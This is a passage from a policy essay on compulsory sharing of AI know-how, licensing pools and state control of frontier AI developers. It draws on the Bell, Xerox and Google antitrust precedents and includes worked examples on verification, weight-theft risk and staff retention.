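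This contract works only if the buyer can't easily do without the patent. AI developers keep most of their methods secret instead of patenting them, so a rival that had learned the methods might keep $95 million of the value after losing the licence. Because losing the licence would cost it only $5 million, the rival would pay no more than that for lessons that cost the seller $10 million to give, and the seller wouldn't give them.

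A seller can also tie know-how to something else the buyer needs. In *Contracting for tacit knowledge*, Arora used data on Indian licensing deals and concluded that know-how contracts may work better when the seller also sells inputs. An AI developer could tie its know-how to regular model updates, which it could stop supplying. Payments can also depend on progress. Dechenaux, Thursby and Thursby surveyed 112 businesses that license university inventions and found that milestone payments and consulting by the inventor work well together.

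### What breaks when the seller is unwilling?

The seller in Arora's model wants the deal, but a frontier developer that teaches a direct competitor may lose customers to that competitor. If the developer expected to lose $200 million of profit, it would want at least $210 million to cover the loss and the cost of teaching. The buyer in the example would pay no more than $70 million at the second stage. The state would have to make up the difference or threaten the developer with a larger loss if it refused.

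A compulsory licence also removes the seller's protection against non-payment. If the state guarantees the buyer's right to use the technology, the seller can't withdraw that right, so the buyer can take the lessons and refuse to pay. The state could force the buyer to pay, but then the seller would be paid even if the lessons were useless. Since neither company can punish the other by ending the deal, a third party has to judge whether the teaching worked.

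### Why did Bell teach other companies to make transistors?

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947 and soon taught other companies to make it. A licence cost $25,000, which IEEE-USA InSight describes as an advance against royalties. According to the Computer History Museum, more than 100 people from 40 licensees came to a symposium in April 1952. Bell's own history, quoted in EEJournal, lists 26 domestic and 14 foreign licensees. PBS gives the total as 26, apparently counting only the American companies.

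The visitors spent six days at the laboratories in New Jersey and two in Allentown, Pennsylvania, where AT&T's manufacturing company was already making transistors. PBS reports that they went home able to build their own. Bell also bound the material into a two-volume set that became known as "Mother Bell's Cookbook".

In SMECC's *Attending the 1951 Symposium*, a Hughes Aircraft engineer who attended that earlier symposium recalls that Bell kept its deepest processing secrets for patent licensees. This resembles Arora's contract, because companies needed the patent licence to get the best teaching.

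Bell had unusual reasons to be generous. AT&T was facing an antitrust suit, and PBS says that Bell's president, Mervin Kelly, wanted to show that the company shared its inventions willingly. Kelly also expected other laboratories to improve the transistor. AT&T made its money from telephones, so it could benefit from those improvements. An AI developer would have much less to gain from teaching a company that sells a competing model.

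### How far did the Xerox order require know-how?

Xerox was less willing to help its competitors. It had about 95 per cent of the American market for plain-paper copiers in the early 1970s, held more than 2,000 patents and refused to license them to rivals making the same kind of copier. It settled an antitrust case in 1975 without admitting it had broken the law.

The Federal Trade Commission's settlement with Xerox (1975) made the company license its copier patents to almost anyone who asked. Each licensee could use three patents free. For each further patent used in a product, it paid 0.5 per cent of its revenue from that product, up to a total of 1.5 per cent. A company that sold $100 million worth of copiers using ten Xerox patents would have owed at most $1.5 million.

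The order covered know-how too, but defined it as "all written materials" that Xerox used to make and service its copiers. These included blueprints, formulae, manuals, test standards and computer programs. Xerox had to start delivering them within 30 days of a licensee's first request and finish within 120. The materials had to enable someone skilled in making similar office machines to make Xerox's.

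This last requirement is the most useful part of the order for AI, because it measures a delivery by what a competent reader can do with it. The order was weaker on tacit knowledge. If a document was unclear, Xerox had to explain it in writing, for a reasonable charge, but did not have to send an engineer or open a factory. The order also covered only know-how that existed in 1975, plus any that Xerox later gave to another American maker or seller of copiers.

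Licensees could acquire unwritten knowledge by hiring the people who have it. For ten years, Xerox could not use contracts to stop its American copier staff from working for others, though it could still enforce their confidentiality agreements.

*Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation* (Mamrak, 2023) estimates that the case led other companies to file about 160 more American patent applications a year, an increase of around 1.4 per cent in the relevant technologies. Almost all the increase came from Japanese companies, mainly established ones with long experience of patenting copier technology. Small Japanese firms and start-ups did not benefit.

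The patent licences probably contributed more to this increase than the manuals. Xerox could require licensees to use its know-how only for manufacturing in the United States, and most of the new inventors were in Japan. But Mamrak does not separate the two effects, and a Japanese company with an American factory could have used both.

A 1983 Federal Trade Commission settlement required Xidex, which made microfilm, to sell technology it had acquired from other companies and give the buyer 12 months of training (*In the Matter of Xidex Corporation*, 1983). That is a precedent for ordering a company to teach, but Xidex had agreed to the terms and had only one buyer to train.

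### What is happening in the Google search case?

In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had earlier found that Google illegally monopolised online search, ordered the company to give "qualified competitors" some data from its search index. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* describes the index as a database of public web pages that can answer users' queries. Google must also share some records of how people use its search engine and supply rivals with search results and advertisements.

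To qualify, a company must show that it will use these benefits to compete with Google in search or AI, according to Mondaq, which sums up the disclosures as "Data, Not Secrets". But Google argued in January 2026 that giving data to companies such as OpenAI could expose trade secrets that it could not recover if it won its appeal (The Star, *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data*, 2026). The European Union has separately ordered Google to share anonymised search data with rivals, including AI chatbots that search the web (Southern, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*, 2026).

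Google pays for a five-member technical committee that helps the government supervise the American order. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing the Technical Committee* argues that the work needs deep expertise and continuous monitoring. The government wanted full-time members paid like senior Silicon Valley executives, while Google wanted part-time members paid more like expert witnesses (PYMNTS). The court appointed three of the five members on 21 January 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026).

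The parties then argued over how much Google could see of what its competitors told the committee. Mehta did not want fear of disclosure to deter the committee from gathering information, according to a later filing by the U.S. Department of Justice. May's *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* (2026) reported that Mehta said in June that Google deserved more information about the committee. At the end of July, the two sides were still negotiating whether anyone could compel the committee's staff to testify, according to the department's *Joint Status Report* (2026).

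Mehta refused in May to suspend the data-sharing order because the sharing was still months away and its potential harm was still unclear (MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026)). Google can ask again for a suspension. It has also accused the government of proposing measures beyond the court's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

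Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

Eight months after Mehta's decision, competitors were still waiting for data that Google already had. A frontier model's weights could lose most of their competitive value in that time. An order to share AI know-how would need a supervisor with staff, pay and confidentiality rules in place before the order took effect.

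### What would the terms be for an AI pool?

An AI order could borrow the test of usefulness from the Xerox case. The developer would have to deliver enough for a team that had already trained a large model to build the next version of the developer's model. That would normally require training code, data mixtures, records of experiments (including failures) and transcripts of staff working with AI systems. Because methods change quickly, the developer would also have to deliver new material every few months.

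Written explanations would be too slow when a training run was failing, so the developer should also lend staff to the recipient. The recipient should choose them from a list of people who had worked on each part of the project, since the developer might otherwise send whoever it could most easily spare. An order could not stop these staff from resigning, but the state could pay them a bonus if the recipient succeeded. The order could also ban non-compete clauses, as the Xerox order did, although California already refuses to enforce most of them.

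The main safeguard would be a test of whether the recipient could reproduce the developer's results. The developer would list its methods and record how much each improved a small model. The supervisor would then pick some of the methods at random, and the recipient would try to reproduce their recorded improvements.

Suppose the developer lists 30 methods and omits a crucial setting from three of them. If a missing setting always makes the test fail, testing five methods would catch the developer 43 per cent of the time, and testing ten would catch it 72 per cent of the time. If withholding the settings saved the developer $200 million, a fine would have to exceed about $460 million with five tests, or $280 million with ten, to deter it.

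A recipient might fail a test by mistake, or on purpose to get more help or avoid paying. A neutral team should therefore repeat any failed test before the supervisor blames the developer. The developer might also leave a method off the list. To catch this, the supervisor could have the neutral team train a small model with the whole recipe and compare its score with the developer's. No small test would show whether the recipient had acquired the judgement needed for a very large run.

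The developer should receive a small payment on delivery and most of the money after the test, because paying the whole sum on delivery would reward it for the number of files it sent. The state would probably have to provide much of the money, since a recipient would rarely pay enough to cover what the developer, its competitor, lost by sharing.

Rights over later improvements affect how much the members keep inventing. Xerox could demand licences to some of its licensees' patents, but usually had to wait at least four years. Four years would be too long for most AI methods, but a shorter delay could preserve part of the reward for inventing them. In the earlier example, a training method was worth $168 million to an owner that could keep it secret. An owner that had to share the method after six months would keep about $53 million of that, and one that had to share it after a year would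 keep about $92 million.

Deciding which companies can join is harder. The Japanese companies that gained most after the Xerox order already knew the technology, so an AI pool would probably transfer the most know-how to companies with experienced staff and plenty of chips. Those companies are also the developer's most dangerous competitors. The order excused Xerox from giving know-how to IBM, which already had its own copier. A government could similarly exclude the strongest competitors from an AI pool, but the weaker ones would need more teaching.

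The terms should bar members from passing on the know-how they receive. Google (2025) argued in its case that letting competitors resell its data would defeat the purpose of the order and endanger users' privacy. For AI, the security risk is a stronger reason for such a ban.

### How much would sharing increase the risk of theft?

Each additional company that holds a copy of the weights is another place they could be stolen from. If each of n companies has a 5 per cent chance of a theft in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

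| Companies with a copy | At least one loss in a year | At least one loss in three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 14% |
| 2 | 10% | 26% |
| 5 | 23% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 79% |

The risks would be correlated, because developers use many of the same chips, cloud services and free programs, so one flaw could expose several of them at once. If each company's risk stayed at 5 per cent, the chance of at least one loss would be lower than the table suggests, because losses would tend to occur together.

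But a pool could raise each company's risk by connecting their systems and giving more people access. Thieves would also look for the member with the weakest security. If four companies each had a 5 per cent risk of a loss in a given year and the fifth had a 20 per cent risk, the chance of at least one loss that year would be 35 per cent.

The 5 per cent figure is only an illustration, and public assessments of developers' security don't provide a better estimate. In 2024, *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the research organisation RAND, identified 38 kinds of attack and defined five levels of security. It concluded that the highest level, meant to withstand the most capable states, was not yet achievable. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it did not claim it could stop the most sophisticated state attackers. Defences have probably improved since then, but AI models have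 also become much better at breaking into computers.

A pool could reduce the danger by leaving out the weights, since records and staff on loan would transfer more of the know-how than the weights would. Each member would then have to pay for its own training run. The records would still need protection, because a thief with enough chips could use them to build a similar model.

### How would developers react in advance?

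A developer that expected such an order could prepare for it, and some kinds of preparation are better documented than others.

| Reaction | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Investing less | Some, but mixed |
| Writing less down | Indirect |
| Splitting up teams | None from these cases |
| Moving abroad | None from these cases |

The best evidence that companies invest less when forced to share comes from Curtiss, which said it had cut back development in the early 1920s because competitors could take both its designs and the orders for them. Mamrak's comparison suggests that Xerox filed roughly 16 to 30 fewer patents a year after the 1975 order than it otherwise would have. That was a reaction to an order already in force, and Xerox may simply have had less reason to patent its inventions. German chemical firms, by contrast, patented more after the United States licensed their patents, but they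 had kept their know-how.

BASF's patents left out how to prepare its catalysts, which shows that a company will withhold written detail from competitors, but not that it would stop keeping records for its own use. Stopping would disrupt an AI developer's work, because its staff and AI systems both rely on written instructions and experiment logs. It could more easily hold sensitive discussions in unrecorded meetings.

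A developer could also divide a project so that no single employee knew the whole recipe. Seconding one person would then transfer little know-how, but the developer's own engineers would find it harder to trace a fault that involved more than one team's work.

Moving abroad would be difficult for a company with most of its staff and chips in the United States, and the government could use export controls to stop it from taking its models. The order against Xerox also covered patents held by its British and Japanese affiliates, so a foreign subsidiary would not necessarily have shielded patents from it. A developer might still put its next laboratory in another country.

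A single handover would give developers less reason to do any of this than a permanent duty to share would, but only if they believed the government would not force another. If the first handover worked, they would have more reason to expect a second.

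## Would direct state control transfer more than licensing or pooling?

Direct control, meaning state ownership or management of a developer, would probably give a government more than a licence or a pool could, as long as the staff stayed and kept trying. Officials who order a developer to share its know-how have to check whether it has left anything out. A government that ran the developer would have less need to check, because it would have the staff, computers, records and weights together. Direct control would not by itself enable anyone else to build a frontier model.

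### What would control add?

A sharing order has to list in advance what the developer must deliver, but a government that owns the developer can keep asking for more. If a training run failed, the government could send in the engineers who had rescued the last failing run and let them decide which old records were relevant.

Common ownership would also remove much of the reason to withhold know-how. In the earlier example, a developer expected to lose $200 million in profit by teaching a competitor. If the state owned both companies, it might not object to that loss, because part of it would be sales moving from one company to the other and part would be customers paying less.

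The managers might still withhold know-how, since they would compete for budgets and credit. The United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952 partly to compete with Los Alamos. The two remained rivals even though the University of California ran both for the government for more than fifty years.

### Would the staff stay?

The best evidence of how much a developer depends on its staff's consent comes from OpenAI. In November 2023, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated him and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman was back after five days. The board legally controlled the company, including its weights and records,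 but could not impose its choice of leader.

Microsoft's behaviour is even more revealing, because it already had a generous licence. A 2023 agreement gave it exclusive rights to commercialise OpenAI's intellectual property and let it place 20 engineers inside the company (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Microsoft also supplied computing power, yet its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that a mass departure "would be very bad for OpenAI and for Microsoft".

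By the morning after the dismissal, Microsoft had set up a subsidiary to hire OpenAI's staff and buy out their shares. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* gives a cost estimate of about $25 billion, or roughly $32 million for each of the 770 employees. Much of that would have paid for shares they already owned, so the figure is not a price for their know-how.

The letter shows what staff threatened to do, but Altman returned before they had to act. Signing carried little risk once most colleagues had signed, and employees also had a financial reason to sign, since investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a high price. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that Microsoft's offer made the threat much more credible.

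If the government took over one developer, its staff could leave for similar jobs at several others. If it took over every American developer at once, the staff would have to work for the state, join a foreign company or a start-up with few chips, or retire. The government could also keep the existing managers and so avoid the kind of removal that OpenAI's staff had objected to.

### Would they work for the state?

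Staff have objected to particular government uses of AI more than to government involvement in general. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided" (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*). They urged their companies to refuse to let the government use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing (Fortune, 2026). Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, left over the controversy.

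In July, by contrast, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including senior executives, asked the government to help build tools for slowing AI down (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A national project with a safety mission might keep many of these people, but one that mainly built weapons would probably lose some.

Protest has also become less effective. In 2018, objections and resignations led Google to give up Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. In 2026, about a thousand employees signed a letter against a new deal that let the military use Gemini for "any lawful purpose", but Google went ahead. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former employee who blames layoffs and Google's closure of internal mailing lists and its internal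 social network. A company may still be able to supply an existing model after a few hundred objectors leave, but its next model could suffer more from the loss of a few people who choose its experiments.

### Could pay or compulsion keep them?

Federal pay scales stop at around $250,000, which the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls a fraction of what industry pays even for median AI talent. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) call for pay in line with the civil service and say that employees who dislike it can go elsewhere. That would save money, but the employees who left would take with them some of the know-how the state had just acquired.

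The state could afford to match what AI companies pay key researchers. If 500 of them each earned $5 million a year, the annual cost would be $2.5 billion, or 1.25 per cent of the $200 billion research budget that Schneier and Sanders say Congress manages. The difficulty would be political, since voters might object to public employees earning that much.

Security clearance is harder to solve with money. American clearances normally require citizenship, and many frontier researchers are Chinese nationals, as *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) points out. The June 2026 export order raised a similar problem for Anthropic's foreign staff because it covered foreign persons. According to LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), the government also typically takes months to hire people and has no way to clear outside experts quickly enough in a crisis.

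Suppose a core team has 200 people and 80 cannot get security clearance. The project keeps 60 per cent of the team, but only 36 per cent of the pairs of colleagues who could discuss the work (7,140 of 19,900). That would slow the spread of unwritten knowledge within the team. The security concern is also real. The Manhattan Project relied heavily on foreign-born scientists, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

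The government has little power to make civilians work. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour except as punishment for a crime, and American courts will not normally order an employee to stay in a job. Military conscription is an exception. In the Second World War the army assigned drafted scientists and engineers to Los Alamos, and in 1950 Congress passed a law for drafting doctors. Congress could pass a similar law for AI researchers, but it would cover only those who can legally be drafted, and conscripts who do only what they are ordered to do may contribute little to research.

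jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, makes this last point from experience as a former engineer at a frontier developer. In the essay's imagined scenario, the government forces Anthropic to retrain a model. The work takes twice as long as usual, then three or four senior people leave, and reorganising their teams slows everyone else down. Investors and customers become nervous, the government rescues the company in return for board seats, and it ends up controlling a developer that has fallen behind.

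This thought experiment assumes that each setback leads to the next. One of its examples has also weakened. The essay says Meta could not regain a place among the leaders by hiring famous researchers, but Meta's Muse Spark model later came near the top. Still, Meta's new staff joined by choice and for very high pay, so the company's recovery does not show that a reluctant team would perform well.

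jhallard also thinks the staff's bargaining power may be temporary. If AI takes over more of the research, a government could wait until a small group of executives ran a largely automated company, then control it by controlling them. But the same change would put more of the know-how in weights and records, which an order to share can reach without a takeover. Automation would make control easier, while reducing its advantage over licensing.

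### What would merging developers involve?

A single national project would have to combine several developers or choose one and leave the others' know-how unused. If it combined them, engineers would have to rewrite some of their fastest code to run on the chips another developer uses. Google trains its models on chips it designs, OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia's, and Anthropic uses Google's, Nvidia's and Amazon's. The project would also have to check whether each company's contracts with publishers and customers allowed it to use that company's data.

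Methods may be harder to combine than equipment. jhallard notes that a developer can use new chips immediately, but may struggle to use an improvement designed for another company's kind of network. Teams also learn different habits, such as how large an experiment must be before they trust it. A merged project would have to pick one method or maintain several, and people whose method was dropped might leave.

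Google's merger of its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, is a fairly encouraging example. Google combined them in April 2023 and announced the first Gemini model that December. But the laboratories had shared an owner since 2014, and both had access to Google's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have neither in common, and some of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with how it was run.

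A successful merger would save computing power, which is one of the benefits Schneier and Sanders expect. If four developers each run 100 experiments, and 50 are the same for all of them, their 400 experiments produce 250 different results. A merged project could get the same results and have enough computing power left for 150 more experiments.

A single project might also make worse choices about which experiments to run. Suppose each of the four companies has a 30 per cent chance of recognising an important new approach, as OpenAI did early with reasoning models. If they judge independently, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one pursues it. A single project twice as likely to recognise it as any one company would have only a 60 per cent chance.

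### Could a contractor keep the team together?

The state could avoid some of these problems by owning a laboratory without employing its staff. At most American national laboratories, the government owns the site and equipment, while a company or university under contract to the government employs the scientists. When the contract changes hands, most of the scientists stay and work for the new contractor. AT&T ran the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory this way from 1949 to 1993, for no profit, and could supply it with managers and methods from Bell.

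A contractor can also pay more than the civil service. Schneier and Sanders want something like national laboratories for AI research but with civil-service pay, which would give up one of the main advantages of using contractors. They would also run the computers separately, like a water or electricity utility. Training staff and hardware engineers often have to diagnose faults together, so separating them could make it harder to combine what they know.

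OODA Loop describes a related proposal based on the Atomic Energy Commission, under which the government would own AI infrastructure and private companies would operate it. The outlet rejects this because it expects more progress from open experimentation.

The weapons laboratories show that contracting can preserve know-how for decades without the government having to learn much of it. The government could order new weapons without its officials knowing how to design one. An AI laboratory run this way would give the government the use of a skilled team, but would not train a second team unless the contract paid for that.

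### What do advocates and opponents want?

The call for a single project is partly a prediction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "we will need the government" to provide a sane chain of command and handle the dangers of superintelligence, but he called his main claim descriptive rather than normative (Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*). The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI that same year.

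*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a more developed case for centralisation. It proposes a public-private partnership led by the United States and its allies, with frontier training at one computing cluster. It argues that this would be safer and less open to misuse because several decision-makers would share control, and more legitimate because several democracies would take part. The proposal is mainly meant to control the technology and does not depend on teaching more companies to build it.

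*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, suggests that a national project would probably have to absorb friendly developers, but its open problems include how to bring them in.

Other advocates care more about ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the left to expropriate AI companies that are becoming part of the security state, and suggests giving their owners "$20 and bus fare". Confiscation would also wipe out the shares of the engineers the state needed. Milder plans would let the engineers keep their shares but transfer no know-how, because a shareholder doesn't learn how to train a model by collecting dividends. In June 2026, for example, President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

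Writers who expect gradual influence think the government will get most of what it wants without a takeover. *Soft Nationalization* predicts that the government will add policy levers one by one as national security seems to require. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* sets out three stages. The government first learns what developers are doing, then sets conditions on their most dangerous models, and finally brings the developers into classified work and gives them priority for chips and power. The article considers this approach a better fit for the American system than ownership, and expects a full takeover only after a crisis or if the earlier stages fail.

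The same article argues that China faces a similar limit despite its stronger powers. Beijing can make a company cooperate, but a nationalised developer could fall behind if its best researchers left or spent their time reporting to officials.

The US government's control over AI companies was still fairly loose in late 2026. In October, President Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force that had no budget or statutory authority. Several leading companies had signed a one-page safety accord with no penalties or timetable, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

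In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright state ownership, and a "soft" version that includes equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that companies discover what works by competing, whereas officials would have to decide which companies and technical solutions to support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

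This is a strong argument against merging the developers, and the example of the four independent bets supports it. It is weaker against a small passive stake, which need not affect any technical decision. Competition also does not help when the government wants to stop every company from releasing a dangerous model, although Thierer's general rules might.

### Does the state want to stop a model, use it or spread it?

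Much of the disagreement comes from treating different aims as one.

| Aim | Tools short of a takeover | What a takeover would add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop a model | Release rules, export controls, limits on chips | Knowledge of unreleased models |
| Use a model | Contracts, priority orders | Control over how the developer trains the next one |
| Spread the ability to build models | Paid sharing, staff on loan, training | Power to reassign engineers |

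In June 2026 the American government took Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline without owning any of Anthropic. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a government project could also block rival training runs by monopolising the computers they need. Officials can stop a model without knowing how to build one, though they need some of that knowledge to judge whether it is dangerous.

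A government can also use a model without knowing how to make it. Google, OpenAI and xAI have agreed to supply models to the Pentagon under contract. A takeover would help if a developer refused, or if the government wanted a say in training, but the government would still depend on the developer's staff to build the next model.

The ability to build models spreads only if people outside the original team learn it. A state that owned a developer could order its engineers to teach outsiders or to keep quiet. The 1946 law that put the United States' nuclear programme under the Atomic Energy Commission also largely ended cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The commission later paid for a school at Oak Ridge where engineers from private companies learned to design reactors.

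A secret national project would probably slow the spread of AI know-how. Engineers would need permission to discuss their work and might have no rival to join. The state could then stop some models and use others, while fewer organisations learned how to build them.

### Is it more dangerous to concentrate capability or to spread it?

If fewer organisations can build powerful models, there are fewer places where a model could be carelessly released or stolen. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 2 per cent chance a year of causing a disaster in one of these ways. The chance of at least one disaster is then 9.6 per cent a year. A single project with the same 2 per cent risk would be safer, unless the chance of the people in charge deliberately abusing their power was more than about 7.8 per cent a year.

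Nobody can estimate that second risk well, and the damage might be harder to undo. Rivals, courts and the police could oppose a company that abused its model, but a government that controlled the only powerful model, as well as the police and the army, might face no effective opposition. The risk also depends on who holds office years from now, because a later government would inherit the project.

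Private ownership also leaves dangerous decisions to a few people. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of AI executives to release models that others could misuse. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. A national AI project could have a similar rule for training and releasing models, enforced by people the president could not dismiss, but a government in a hurry might leave it out.

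Spreading the ability to build frontier models is also hard to reverse, because engineers cannot unlearn what the state made others teach them. If a government is worried about a particular model, a temporary restriction that courts can review seems safer than a takeover or compulsory teaching. Officials could lift the restriction in a day, but they could not easily rebuild a company whose staff had left after a takeover.
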